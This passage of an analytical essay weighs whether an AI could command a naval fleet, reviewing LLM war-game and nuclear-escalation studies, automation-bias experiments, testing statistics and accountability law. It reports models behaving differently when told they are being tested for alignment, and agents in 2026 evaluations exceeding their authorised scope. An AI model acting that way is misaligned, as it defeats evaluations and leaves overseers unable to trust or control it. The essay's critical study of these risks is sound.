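GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose ten, and GPT-4o chose nine. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon do the targeting.

The president's instructions told the teams to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation, in that order. When the researchers added these priorities, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels, and the other two models became less likely to hold fire unless fired upon. Perhaps the models gave so much weight to protecting American lives that avoiding escalation barely counted. This should worry officers who hope to guide an AI commander with a short statement of intent.

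The models also played much the same way whether the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. Their simulated staff meetings kept up what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", whereas somebody on a real staff would have objected.

All of those models are long out of date. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used the newer GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with no human players. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the program occasionally replaced a move with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

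At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The table shows the share of its games in which each model reached each level of escalation.

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached threats of a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one game, by choice) |
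| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two games, both by accident) |

The list of actions included eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to surrender, but no model ever chose one. The models de-escalated only by using less force.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every match against the other models. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games, and the median of its highest moves rose from nuclear posturing to beyond the threat of a strategic strike. A navy that had tested it only in open-ended games would have underestimated how far it could escalate.

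The rules encouraged some of this. The side that chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to the difference in violence, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that kept escalating was often playing well. Payne also notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Still, a real commander may face similar incentives, and the fleet's owners would want to know that she would sometimes accept a loss.

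*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far, and it measures single decisions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, about half of them on escalation. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave about 380,000 answers to versions of these scenarios with different countries and wordings. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time, and nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose to use them most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also chose not to escalate at all more often than any other model.

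Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times and shuffled the order of the options. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation questions. A model that gave its most common answer about 84.5% of the time, and a different one about one time in six, would produce roughly that figure (0.845⁵ ≈ 0.43). An AI fleet commander this inconsistent would treat identical boats differently for no reason. Engineers can make a model give the same answer to the same input every time, but this only hides how close the decision was.

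Small changes in the question also shift the answer. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues add that in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. The country being advised may be a good reason to decide differently, but the language used for reasoning plainly isn't.

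### Why a game is not a war

Supporters of AI command have good reasons to discount these findings. The models had nothing at stake, most of the scenarios were about national leaders and not fleets, and a navy would train a system for the job rather than use a chatbot. The benchmark has no correct answers, so a high score for nuclear threats isn't necessarily bad. Most of the studies had no human players, so they can't show that people would have chosen better.

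The experts in Lamparth and colleagues' game also knew that nobody would die, yet they differed from GPT-4o on 12 of the 21 actions. The artificial setting can't easily explain that difference, unless it affects people and models differently.

An AI system may well judge war differently when it is told that it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He varied the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Half of the time, he added a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. With that sentence, every model's score fell, and the average dropped from 20.7 to 7.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

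The sentence also changed which factor most affected the models' answers. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12, mainly because success and public support lost influence. Chupilkin found no clear increase, on average, in the relative weight of civilian deaths.

In the strait, the equivalent would be a navy whose factor of three appeared or disappeared depending on one sentence in its orders. Chupilkin says his experiment doesn't establish deception, and his scenarios were only lists of "high" and "low". But given his result, the objection that a game is not a war also makes good conduct in a game weak evidence of good conduct in a war. A navy has little other evidence before the first battle.

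### Reasoning from thin evidence

Some critics think command is beyond machine learning in principle, so better models won't help. Hunter and Bowen argued in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) that machine learning is inductive, meaning it generalises from many past cases. They say war demands abductive reasoning, which looks for the best explanation of a few facts, often ones that don't fit the usual pattern. They conclude that more data or computing power can't close the gap, because inductive reasoning can't replace abductive reasoning.

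*Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, in a Marine Corps University journal, retells an apocryphal story about American planners who fed all their data on the Vietnam War into a computer and asked when they would win. The answer was that they had won in 1965. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) make a similar point at the start of *Artificial Intelligence in War*, citing Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who thought that no model could support a commander at all times.

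Petrov's decision fits Hunter and Bowen's description well. He had never seen a real attack, so he couldn't generalise from earlier ones. He asked what would explain a warning of five missiles, and a faulty satellite explained it better than a war did. But the crew of the *Vincennes* was reasoning abductively too. An aircraft from a military airport was approaching during a battle and ignoring warnings, and an attack seemed to explain this best. Abduction produces guesses, which somebody still has to check against evidence such as the altitude readings.

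Current models can also produce such guesses. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it did. Gemini wrote that this "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, which was a good explanation of thin evidence, but it forecast only another threat. GPT-5.2 went further, an accident under the rules turned its move into all-out war, and Gemini lost. Gemini had found the right explanation but given it too little weight, as people often do. The best tool in the Air Force's DASH experiments also outperformed officers on unfamiliar problems, although engineers had prepared its background material.

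So machines can probably reason in this way to some extent. How a system learned doesn't determine what it can do afterwards, and officers also learn from past cases. But a weaker version of Hunter and Bowen's argument still holds. A model's training helps least in unusual situations, and a navy can't test for them thoroughly because it can't think of them all. An enemy will also look for those situations. The episode notes for Hunter and Bowen's interview on the podcast Angry Planet include the line "Targeting things is a command decision". If that is right, the argument applies to software that nominates targets as well as to an AI commander.

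### Acting for the right reasons

Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk supports taking people off ships, but he has also helped make a case against letting machines choose whom to kill. *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) offers two objections. One is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, so a machine that works from such a list will sometimes make serious mistakes.

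Language models have made much of this argument outdated. They learn from examples of human writing, including a great deal of moral argument, so nobody has to give them a complete list of rules. They may still judge badly, as the war games suggest, but not because a programmer failed to write down every moral rule.

The other objection would hold even if the machine never made a mistake. Purves and colleagues imagine a soldier who kills only lawful targets but does it because he hates their race. Most people would object to sending him to war, even though he kills the same people a decent soldier would. A sociopath who follows every rule but cares about nobody is troubling in a similar way. They argue that a machine is like the sociopath because it can't act for moral reasons. Armies do enlist a few sociopaths by accident, but putting a machine in command of a fleet would be a deliberate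 choice.

Models now write moral-sounding reasons for their choices. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 wrote that its nuclear strikes would avoid population centres. But it is hard to know whether a stated reason had anything to do with the choice. If a man cared far less about winning whenever an examiner was in the room, we would doubt that conscience guided him, and Chupilkin's models behaved much like that. A navy therefore has little ground for assuming that today's models act for reasons, though this doesn't prove that no machine ever could.

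Purves and colleagues allow that their objection could be outweighed if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. Their example is a landmine that could recognise civilians and spare them. Unlike an ordinary mine, it would choose whom to kill, and would do so without moral reasons, but it would surely be an improvement. Someone floating in the strait would probably also rather be spared by a machine that had no reason for holding fire than be shot by an officer with noble motives.

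The objection is also limited to cases where the software itself decides that people should die, as it might with the fast boat. It doesn't apply when an admiral has already picked the enemy squadron her fleet will attack, or when the fleet shoots down an incoming missile, which has nobody aboard.

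## How trust in a machine commander is earned and lost

Suppose a navy builds an AI that judges unidentified boats better than its officers do. The navy still has to find that out, and its officers have to act on that knowledge. They may ignore a good system, or let a bad one fire because nobody checked it.

Trust is an attitude. An officer who trusts the AI expects it to decide well. Reliance is behavior, such as letting the AI fire without looking at the evidence herself. Trustworthiness is a property of the AI, which has it if it does decide well in the conditions it will meet.

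Officers' reliance on an AI doesn't always match their trust in it. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers can approve AI they don't trust, and calls this a serious problem. An officer might do so because a rival's software is faster, or because her admiral has already bought the system. She might also trust an AI that her orders forbid her to use.

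### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than their own judgement. An officer in the strait who approves every attack the software proposes adds nothing to its safety. If she refuses every one, the software is useless and the boats with explosives get through.

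*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, said to come from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

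People who knew least about AI changed their answers after about 20% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25% for people with middling knowledge and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand AI. But these figures include cases where the AI was right and people should have followed its advice, so they measure reliance rather than error. The figure for the most knowledgeable group is also uncertain, since only 25 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

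A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI was wrong, cadets changed their answers to match it about 8% of the time, compared with about 18% for the comparison group, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views on AI.

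The cadets seemed no better than the public at accepting good advice. In about 44% of trials, they kept their own answer when the AI was right, compared with about 45% for the public. These figures probably overstate aversion, because the number of trials suggests that they include people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had no reason to change it.

The cadets were much less likely than the public to follow bad advice. But the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the comparison can't separate the effect of West Point's training from that of the kind of person who goes there. The cadets also sensibly changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference.

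*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closer to real targeting because it tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close copy of a system that proposes strikes. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong aversion to the AI, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) summarises what seems to be the same study, which he ran with two colleagues. He reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, but the difference disappeared when they received more detail. He found no automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study.

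Explanations help only if they lead officers to accept more good recommendations without accepting more bad ones. A plausible explanation can make a bad recommendation look good. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that both simplistic and very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

People may also behave differently in a real war. Press reports on Lavender, software Israel used to identify suspected fighters in Gaza, described operators approving targets in about 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong, and that the way the system was used reflected the level of confidence commanders had accepted. If so, commanders had already made the important choice when operators began reviewing names.

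### What officers want from an AI

The officers who might one day hand a fleet over to an AI are older than cadets and have more to lose. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports on an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. Each officer rated imaginary AI systems in a war against a strong enemy. The systems differed in nine ways, including their precision, purpose, how many civilians they killed and who regulated them.

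The officers trusted systems that shared control with people more than fully autonomous ones, but they didn't reject full autonomy outright. On a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), they gave shared-control systems an average of 0.68 and fully autonomous systems 0.59. Full autonomy reduced trust more when a system's purpose was to carry out strikes, and one officer wrote that "AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision".

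Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust, and the deadliest systems averaged 0.47. Greater precision and international regulation both raised trust. Trust did not clearly depend on which other countries had adopted the technology. This complicates the argument that a navy must delegate because its rival has. A rival's speed may push officers into relying on an AI, but in this survey it didn't make them trust the AI.

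These were ratings of short descriptions, so they show which features officers like on paper. They don't show how an officer would behave after six months beside a system that had always been right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. If the software in the strait is wrong about one boat in 20, the officer will see mistakes every day and keep checking. If it is wrong about one in 10,000, she may go months without seeing one. **A good record can therefore weaken the human check that a navy was counting on to catch the next mistake.**

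An officer can also fail to act because the software raised no alarm. Neither of the aircraft experiments tested this error, but it may be the more important one for a large fleet. With forty vessels to watch, she will probably look only at the boats the software marks as suspicious.

### The Patriot shoot-downs

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that started with errors in the automated tracking and identification systems and got worse because organisations used the automatic settings by default.

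On 23 March a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the Patriot operators had about a minute to decide. The British inquiry found that the operators had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. It also concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

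Ten days later a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Scharre, the system showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so that was enough for it to fire. Unlike the crew that shot down the Tornado, which had trusted a wrong classification, this crew seems to have misunderstood how much it had already delegated to the system.

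The *Vincennes* crew made the opposite mistake in 1988, when it disregarded correct data about Flight 655. Operators needed to know when the machine was likely to be wrong, because telling them to trust it more, or to trust it less, would have prevented one disaster and perhaps encouraged another.

That is very hard to learn from an ordinary week's work. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the campaign and only nine ballistic missile attacks. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 flights is roughly one in 20,000, although many of those flights never came near a battery. That rate is low by most standards, but it was still bad enough for the board to call for more human oversight. The Army lost some of its trust in the automatic mode but kept using the Patriot.

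### After a visible mistake

People often abandon software after seeing it fail, even when the alternative is worse. In five experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do. Participants then chose whether to stake a bonus on a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model at work were less likely to choose it because they had seen it make mistakes, even when they had also seen it beat the human.

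A good test report might not win such people back. Horowitz and Kahn found that respondents with below-average trust in AI paid little attention to whether the software had been extensively tested. In another study, Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. Letting naval officers adjust how cautious their fleet's AI is would probably make them more comfortable with it, but it would make the fleet safer only if they adjusted it well.

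Abandoning an AI commander after one mistake could be more reasonable than abandoning a forecasting model. People expect a forecast to be a little off, and the next error may well go the other way. A flaw in an AI's training may cause the same mistake with every similar boat, so an officer who switches the AI off until engineers find the cause isn't irrational, even if its average record is better than hers.

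Navies lose confidence in software too, though their reasons are harder to separate. In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat ran into it. The Maritime Executive (2025) describes video in which the moving boat hits a wave, rides over the other's foredeck and seems to carry on. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, had each made one of the boats. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

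Reuters, which obtained the video, cites a person with direct knowledge who blamed software failures and human error in both cases. Communication had broken down between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. A single controller could face the same problem, because it would also have to send orders through such connections to vessels from several makers. Excellent judgement would not help if a boat misinterpreted an order or stopped responding when told to hold position.

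After the collision, the Pentagon indefinitely paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, one of the firms that supplied the autonomy software. The Navy office that bought drone boats was under review and could be closed. These setbacks were not due to the tests alone. A senior Pentagon aide had publicly questioned the programme in April, and the Navy had fired the office's head after an investigation into a complaint against him.

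The Navy was soon relying on Saronic again, whether or not its confidence had fully recovered. Within a year, Saronic's Corsairs had picked up an Apache crew and attacked an Iranian naval base. Officials said a person was steering during the rescue, so the Navy could rely on the boat's hull and radio without relying much on its autonomy. That is a sensible way to rebuild trust, but it provides little evidence about whether the boat could make decisions without a person.

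### Thirty thousand clean trials

A navy could try to establish trustworthiness by testing, and the mathematics shows how much testing it would take. Suppose an AI makes a wrong decision with probability *p* each time. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If testers want to be 95% confident, they look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

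(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 trials without an error, for example, the testers can be 95% confident that the AI is wrong less than about 1% of the time, but they can't conclude that it is never wrong. The table shows how many error-free trials they need for stricter or looser standards, and how long that takes if they stage 20 encounters with boats a day.

| Rate of wrong decisions to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 20 a day |
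|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 30 | 2 days |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 4 years |

A single failure lengthens the testing, because the testers then need about 47,000 trials in total to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 is not very strict for a fleet. If each of forty vessels meets five harmless boats a day, the AI must judge 200 of them daily, and at that rate it would wrongly attack one about every 50 days. One of Lushenko's officers wanted precision above 95% from strike systems that had no human to hold accountable. If precision means the share of strikes that hit the right target, that standard still allows up to one wrong strike in 20.

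Supporters of AI command can fairly object that no admiral has ever passed 30,000 trials. If the AI only has to beat an officer who wrongly calls 10% of harmless boats hostile, about 30 trials without an error are enough. So the amount of testing needed depends heavily on whether people demand a better commander or a nearly perfect one. But a navy has also watched its officers for decades, and it knows roughly how tired or frightened people go wrong. It has much less experience of how software goes wrong, and software that handles hard cases well may still fail on an easy one.

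The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the war. A simulator could run 30,000 encounters overnight, but the simulated fishermen would behave as the programmers expected. If most of those encounters are nearly identical, they count as far fewer than 30,000. An enemy also doesn't choose encounters at random. If it finds a manoeuvre that fools the AI, it can use it every day, however rare that manoeuvre was in the tests.

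Testers also assume that the software stays the same. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which AI agents weaken. After a week at sea, an agent that keeps a memory is no longer quite the system that passed the test, even if nobody has updated it. It may also consult sources that its testers never saw. Chupilkin's experiment suggests that some models answer differently when they are told that they are being tested. A clean record from such a model is weaker evidence of how it will behave outside a test.

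Richard and colleagues think testing can still support narrow claims, such as that a system works within a defined mission and obeys limits that other software enforces while it runs. They propose that the evidence should expire under stated conditions, and that someone should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For the strait, a navy might certify the AI to block and identify boats in one area for three months, with a mechanical lock on the guns. That would be a reasonable way to earn trust, but the certificate would cover only control of the fleet, not command of it.

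A navy could gather more evidence by letting the AI propose decisions for a year while officers made the real ones. At 200 boats a day, it would collect 30,000 cases in five months, in the waters where the fleet operates. Someone would have to find out afterwards who was on each boat. Few of the cases would involve an attack, so the navy would learn much less about how the AI fights than about how it treats fishermen.

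### Whether the Pentagon is checking

Evidence from service is useful only if someone collects it. On 14 October 2026 GAO published a review of ten of the more than 300 Pentagon projects that use AI. They included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* describes what an official from each project told the auditors.

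Six of the ten respondents said that their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. This may not be bad, since those teams were at least looking for risks. More troubling, four said that their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously once it was in use, although the principles encourage such monitoring.

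Most of the teams had at least started to follow the principles, and some projects were still at an early stage. The principles come from a 2021 memo and aren't binding. Ten projects are also too few to judge the other 290 or so by. But the office that helps to teach the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023, and by February 2026 it had filled only three posts. The Pentagon agreed with GAO that it should address the shortage and define responsibilities more clearly, but it had done neither by 22 October.

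Hegseth had said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He may be right about a tool that sorts supply requests, since someone can correct a bad answer the next day. But an imperfectly aligned AI in command of a fleet could protect tankers by sinking every boat that comes near them. A navy in a hurry would also find it hardest to spend four years on trials, or to stop using a system when its certificate expires.

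### Agents that exceeded their authority

AI companies' experience in 2026 is another reason for caution. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in their evaluation programmes in which AI agents exceeded what the testers had authorised. In September, OpenAI shelved the release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In an AI commander, this failing is more basic than poor aim, because rules of engagement only work if the commander follows them.

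It is unclear how far this carries over to naval software. The agents tested were general-purpose and worked on computer tasks, with many possible ways to reach a goal. A program that can only steer a boat doesn't have those options. The rules Aegis uses to decide which incoming missiles to shoot down can be badly written, but the system won't search for a way around them. It would be a mistake to distrust every autonomous vessel because of how general-purpose agents behaved in a test.

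An AI commander would be harder to confine because it needs wide discretion and many ways to act, whether it is deciding which tanker to leave unprotected or how to treat a boat nobody anticipated. Developers might well build it on a general-purpose model, since those models are the best available at handling unfamiliar situations. If a navy makes the software narrower, the incidents of 2026 apply to it less, but it can also command less. Locks outside the AI's control would help whether the software is narrow or general. For example, the navy could require a separate system to release the weapons, though the AI would then no longer have full command.

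OpenAI's decision can also be read more favourably. In this case, the company's testing found the problem before the release, and the company accepted a commercial loss. A navy should want a supplier that does this, but it should also ask whether the supplier could have found the same fault in a system that behaved well in every test and failed only in a war.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon alone decide how far to trust them. It declined to drop two restrictions on military use, one of which covered fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's frontier models weren't reliable enough to power them. He said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability.

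The Pentagon answered that it didn't want AI weapons that operate without human involvement, but had to be able to use the models for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain.

In their statements on autonomous weapons, Amodei and Parnell disagreed about who should decide when Claude is ready to choose targets. Amodei didn't claim that machines must never do so, and Parnell didn't claim that Claude was ready. The Pentagon has a good argument that elected governments, not companies, should settle how a country fights. But the law can permit uses for which the model isn't accurate enough, and a contract that allows every lawful use would allow those too.

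Anthropic's warning deserves some weight because the company knows its models better than its customers do, and its refusal put a large contract at risk. The warning is weaker evidence about other kinds of systems, such as missile defences that follow fixed rules. Neither statement specified an acceptable error rate, so a better model would have no agreed test to pass.

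## Who answers for the fleet's use of force

Even a very accurate AI commander would probably attack a few harmless boats a year. When a human captain sinks a fishing boat by mistake, her navy can investigate her, relieve her of command or put her on trial. If software chose the target, the fishermen's families may have nobody to blame. Some opponents think this lack of accountability is reason enough to forbid AI command, however well the software performs.

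It is difficult to determine who answers for a fleet's use of force when no person gave the order to fire. Taking the crews off the ships doesn't create this problem, because an admiral who orders an empty ship to fire answers for that order just as she would if the ship had a crew.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of this objection in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. Perhaps the software calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A pilot who did this would be a war criminal, and Sparrow asked who the criminal would be if there was no pilot. He argued as follows:

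1. A state fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The people who programmed an autonomous weapon can't fairly answer for what it decides to do.
3. The officer who sent it can't either.
4. Nor can the machine.
5. A state that uses such a weapon is therefore not fighting justly.

Sparrow thought we owe it to the people we kill, including enemies, to have somebody take responsibility for their deaths. He didn't hold the programmers responsible, because they may have warned the buyer about the system's limits, and because a system that learns will make choices they didn't program or foresee. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The officer's orders influence the machine but don't determine what it does, so the more it decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame her. Sparrow also thought only something we can punish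 can be responsible, which rules out the machine because it can't suffer.

Andreas Matthias had named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. The gap arises when no person can fairly answer for a wrong because a machine made the decision. Sparrow's argument applies to an AI that decides whether a fast boat in a strait is an enemy. Because he accepted that people answer for simpler weapons, it doesn't apply to a fleet that only steers itself, or to one that shoots down missiles under rules a captain has chosen.

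### Finding someone to blame

The most direct reply is that the admiral who deploys the fleet answers for a risk she knew about. A gunner who shells an enemy position beside a village can't tell where each shell will land, but he knows roughly how widely they scatter. If that is too dangerous for the village and he fires anyway, he is to blame. An admiral who has seen her AI's test results is in a similar position. Sparrow anticipated this reply and objected that a shell doesn't choose its target. But even if the AI chooses the targets, the admiral is still responsible for choosing to put it in command.

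This works less well if she didn't know about the risk. Suppose the AI attacks every boat that tows a certain kind of net, and no test included one. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a sufficiently senior person could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. That would guarantee that there is somebody to blame, but it might not be fair. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She takes the blame for a system that she barely controlled. **A navy can always name an officer to take the blame, but this is fair only if she had a real chance to prevent the killing.**

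Simpson and Müller reject Sparrow's opening premise. Engineers build bridges to a standard that tolerates a very small chance of collapse. If a bridge meets a reasonable standard but still collapses and kills people, it may be nobody's fault. They think a robot's mistakes could be like this, provided that somebody answers for setting the standard. This is convincing for genuine errors but less so for Sparrow's own example, in which a robot kills prisoners to avoid having to guard them, because no standard should tolerate that.

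States also answer for their armed forces, whether or not any individual is guilty. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died on Flight 655, without accepting legal liability. A state could compensate an AI's victims in the same way, and the law professor Rebecca Crootof argued in *War Torts* (2016) that states should have to pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons. Compensation helps families and gives governments a reason to be careful, but the taxpayers who pay for it had no part in the decision to use force.

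Large organisations already divide responsibility among so many people that each person can end up with almost none. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had misidentified the building, and people and equipment at several levels contributed to the mistake. The military disciplined 16 people administratively and charged nobody with a crime. The Navy did not punish the captain of the *Vincennes*, who later received a medal for his time in command.

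Supporters can fairly say that having a human commander doesn't guarantee that anyone will be held accountable for a mistake. But investigators could ask the *Vincennes* crew what they had seen and why they believed it, and the answers helped explain the disaster. An AI could also explain its actions, but its explanation might have little to do with the real cause. The navy would need records of what the system received and did, and it would have to decide before the fleet sailed who would answer for the system's actions.

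### What the law asks of an admiral

Under the rule of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of her subordinates' crimes even if she never ordered them. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, has three main requirements. She must have had effective control over the forces. She must have known about the crimes, or should have known given the circumstances. And she must have failed to take the reasonable measures in her power to prevent or stop them, or to report them for prosecution.

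Read literally, this rule requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and software can't commit one, so the rule doesn't cover an admiral whose AI sinks a fishing boat. States could extend the rule by treaty, but a court could also treat the AI as a weapon and judge the admiral's own decision to use it. Under the Rome Statute, guilt normally requires that a person intended a result or knew it would happen in the ordinary course of events. An admiral who expects a few mistaken attacks a year knows, in a sense, that they will happen, but she isn't trying to attack civilians, and a court would probably acquit her if she had taken every precaution she could. Military law can deal with lesser faults. For example, an American officer can be guilty of dereliction of duty through simple neglect.

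Command responsibility is a useful guide to what an admiral should have to do, even if it doesn't strictly apply. The table applies the doctrine's tests to a fleet that attacks fishermen.

| Situation | What the admiral knows | What she can do | Case against her |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mistaken attack, after thorough tests | That the AI is occasionally wrong | Nothing in time | Weak |
| Second attack on the same type of boat | That the AI misjudges this type | Lock the guns or recall the fleet | Strong |
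| Several attacks, but she never read the logs | Nothing, because she didn't look | Read the logs | Fairly strong, as she should have known |
| Several attacks while the link is jammed | Nothing until contact returns | Nothing until contact returns | Depends on what she allowed beforehand |

Courts have dealt with commanders who lost contact with their forces. Japanese troops killed large numbers of civilians in Manila in 1945, and their general, Tomoyuki Yamashita, said he hadn't known and that American attacks had cut his communications. An American military commission sentenced him to death, and the Supreme Court let the sentence stand. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, objecting that the United States had done its best to destroy Yamashita's control over his troops and then condemned him for losing it. The International Criminal Court was more lenient in 2018. Its appeals judges acquitted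 Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had committed crimes in a neighbouring country, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties he faced as a remote commander.

An admiral with an AI fleet has less of an excuse than either man. She knows before the fleet sails that an enemy may jam the link. She can set the guns to lock whenever contact fails, or limit where and when the AI may fire. If she does neither, she can't fairly plead afterwards that nobody could reach the fleet.

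### Whether an empty ship is a warship

Under Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), a warship must belong to a state's armed forces and carry marks that show its nationality. Its commander must be an officer commissioned by the government and named on the official list of officers. It must also have a crew under regular military discipline. The United States has never joined the convention, but it uses the same definition.

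The last two conditions go back to a Hague convention of 1907 on turning merchant ships into warships. Governments had agreed in 1856 to abolish privateers, private ships licensed to attack enemy trade, and didn't want the practice to return under another name. A commissioned officer and a disciplined crew meant that a state was answerable for the ship's use of force, so the definition is partly about Sparrow's question of responsibility.

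A warship has immunity, so on the high seas no other state may board, search or seize it. An uncrewed vessel can probably get this protection without being a warship, because Article 96 gives the same immunity to any ship that a state uses only for non-commercial government service. In its legal handbook, the US Navy claims immunity for its uncrewed craft on this basis. But a vessel without a crew is easy to steal whatever its legal status, and other navies have taken American ones. A Chinese ship took an underwater drone off the Philippines in December 2016 and returned it five days later. In August 2022 an Iranian ship took a sailing drone in tow in the Gulf, and released it when the US Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter.

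Warship status matters more in wartime because, by long custom, only warships and military aircraft may carry out attacks at sea, stop neutral merchant ships to search them, or enforce a blockade. If the forty vessels in the strait aren't warships, their owner may be breaking this rule even when they fire at a lawful target.

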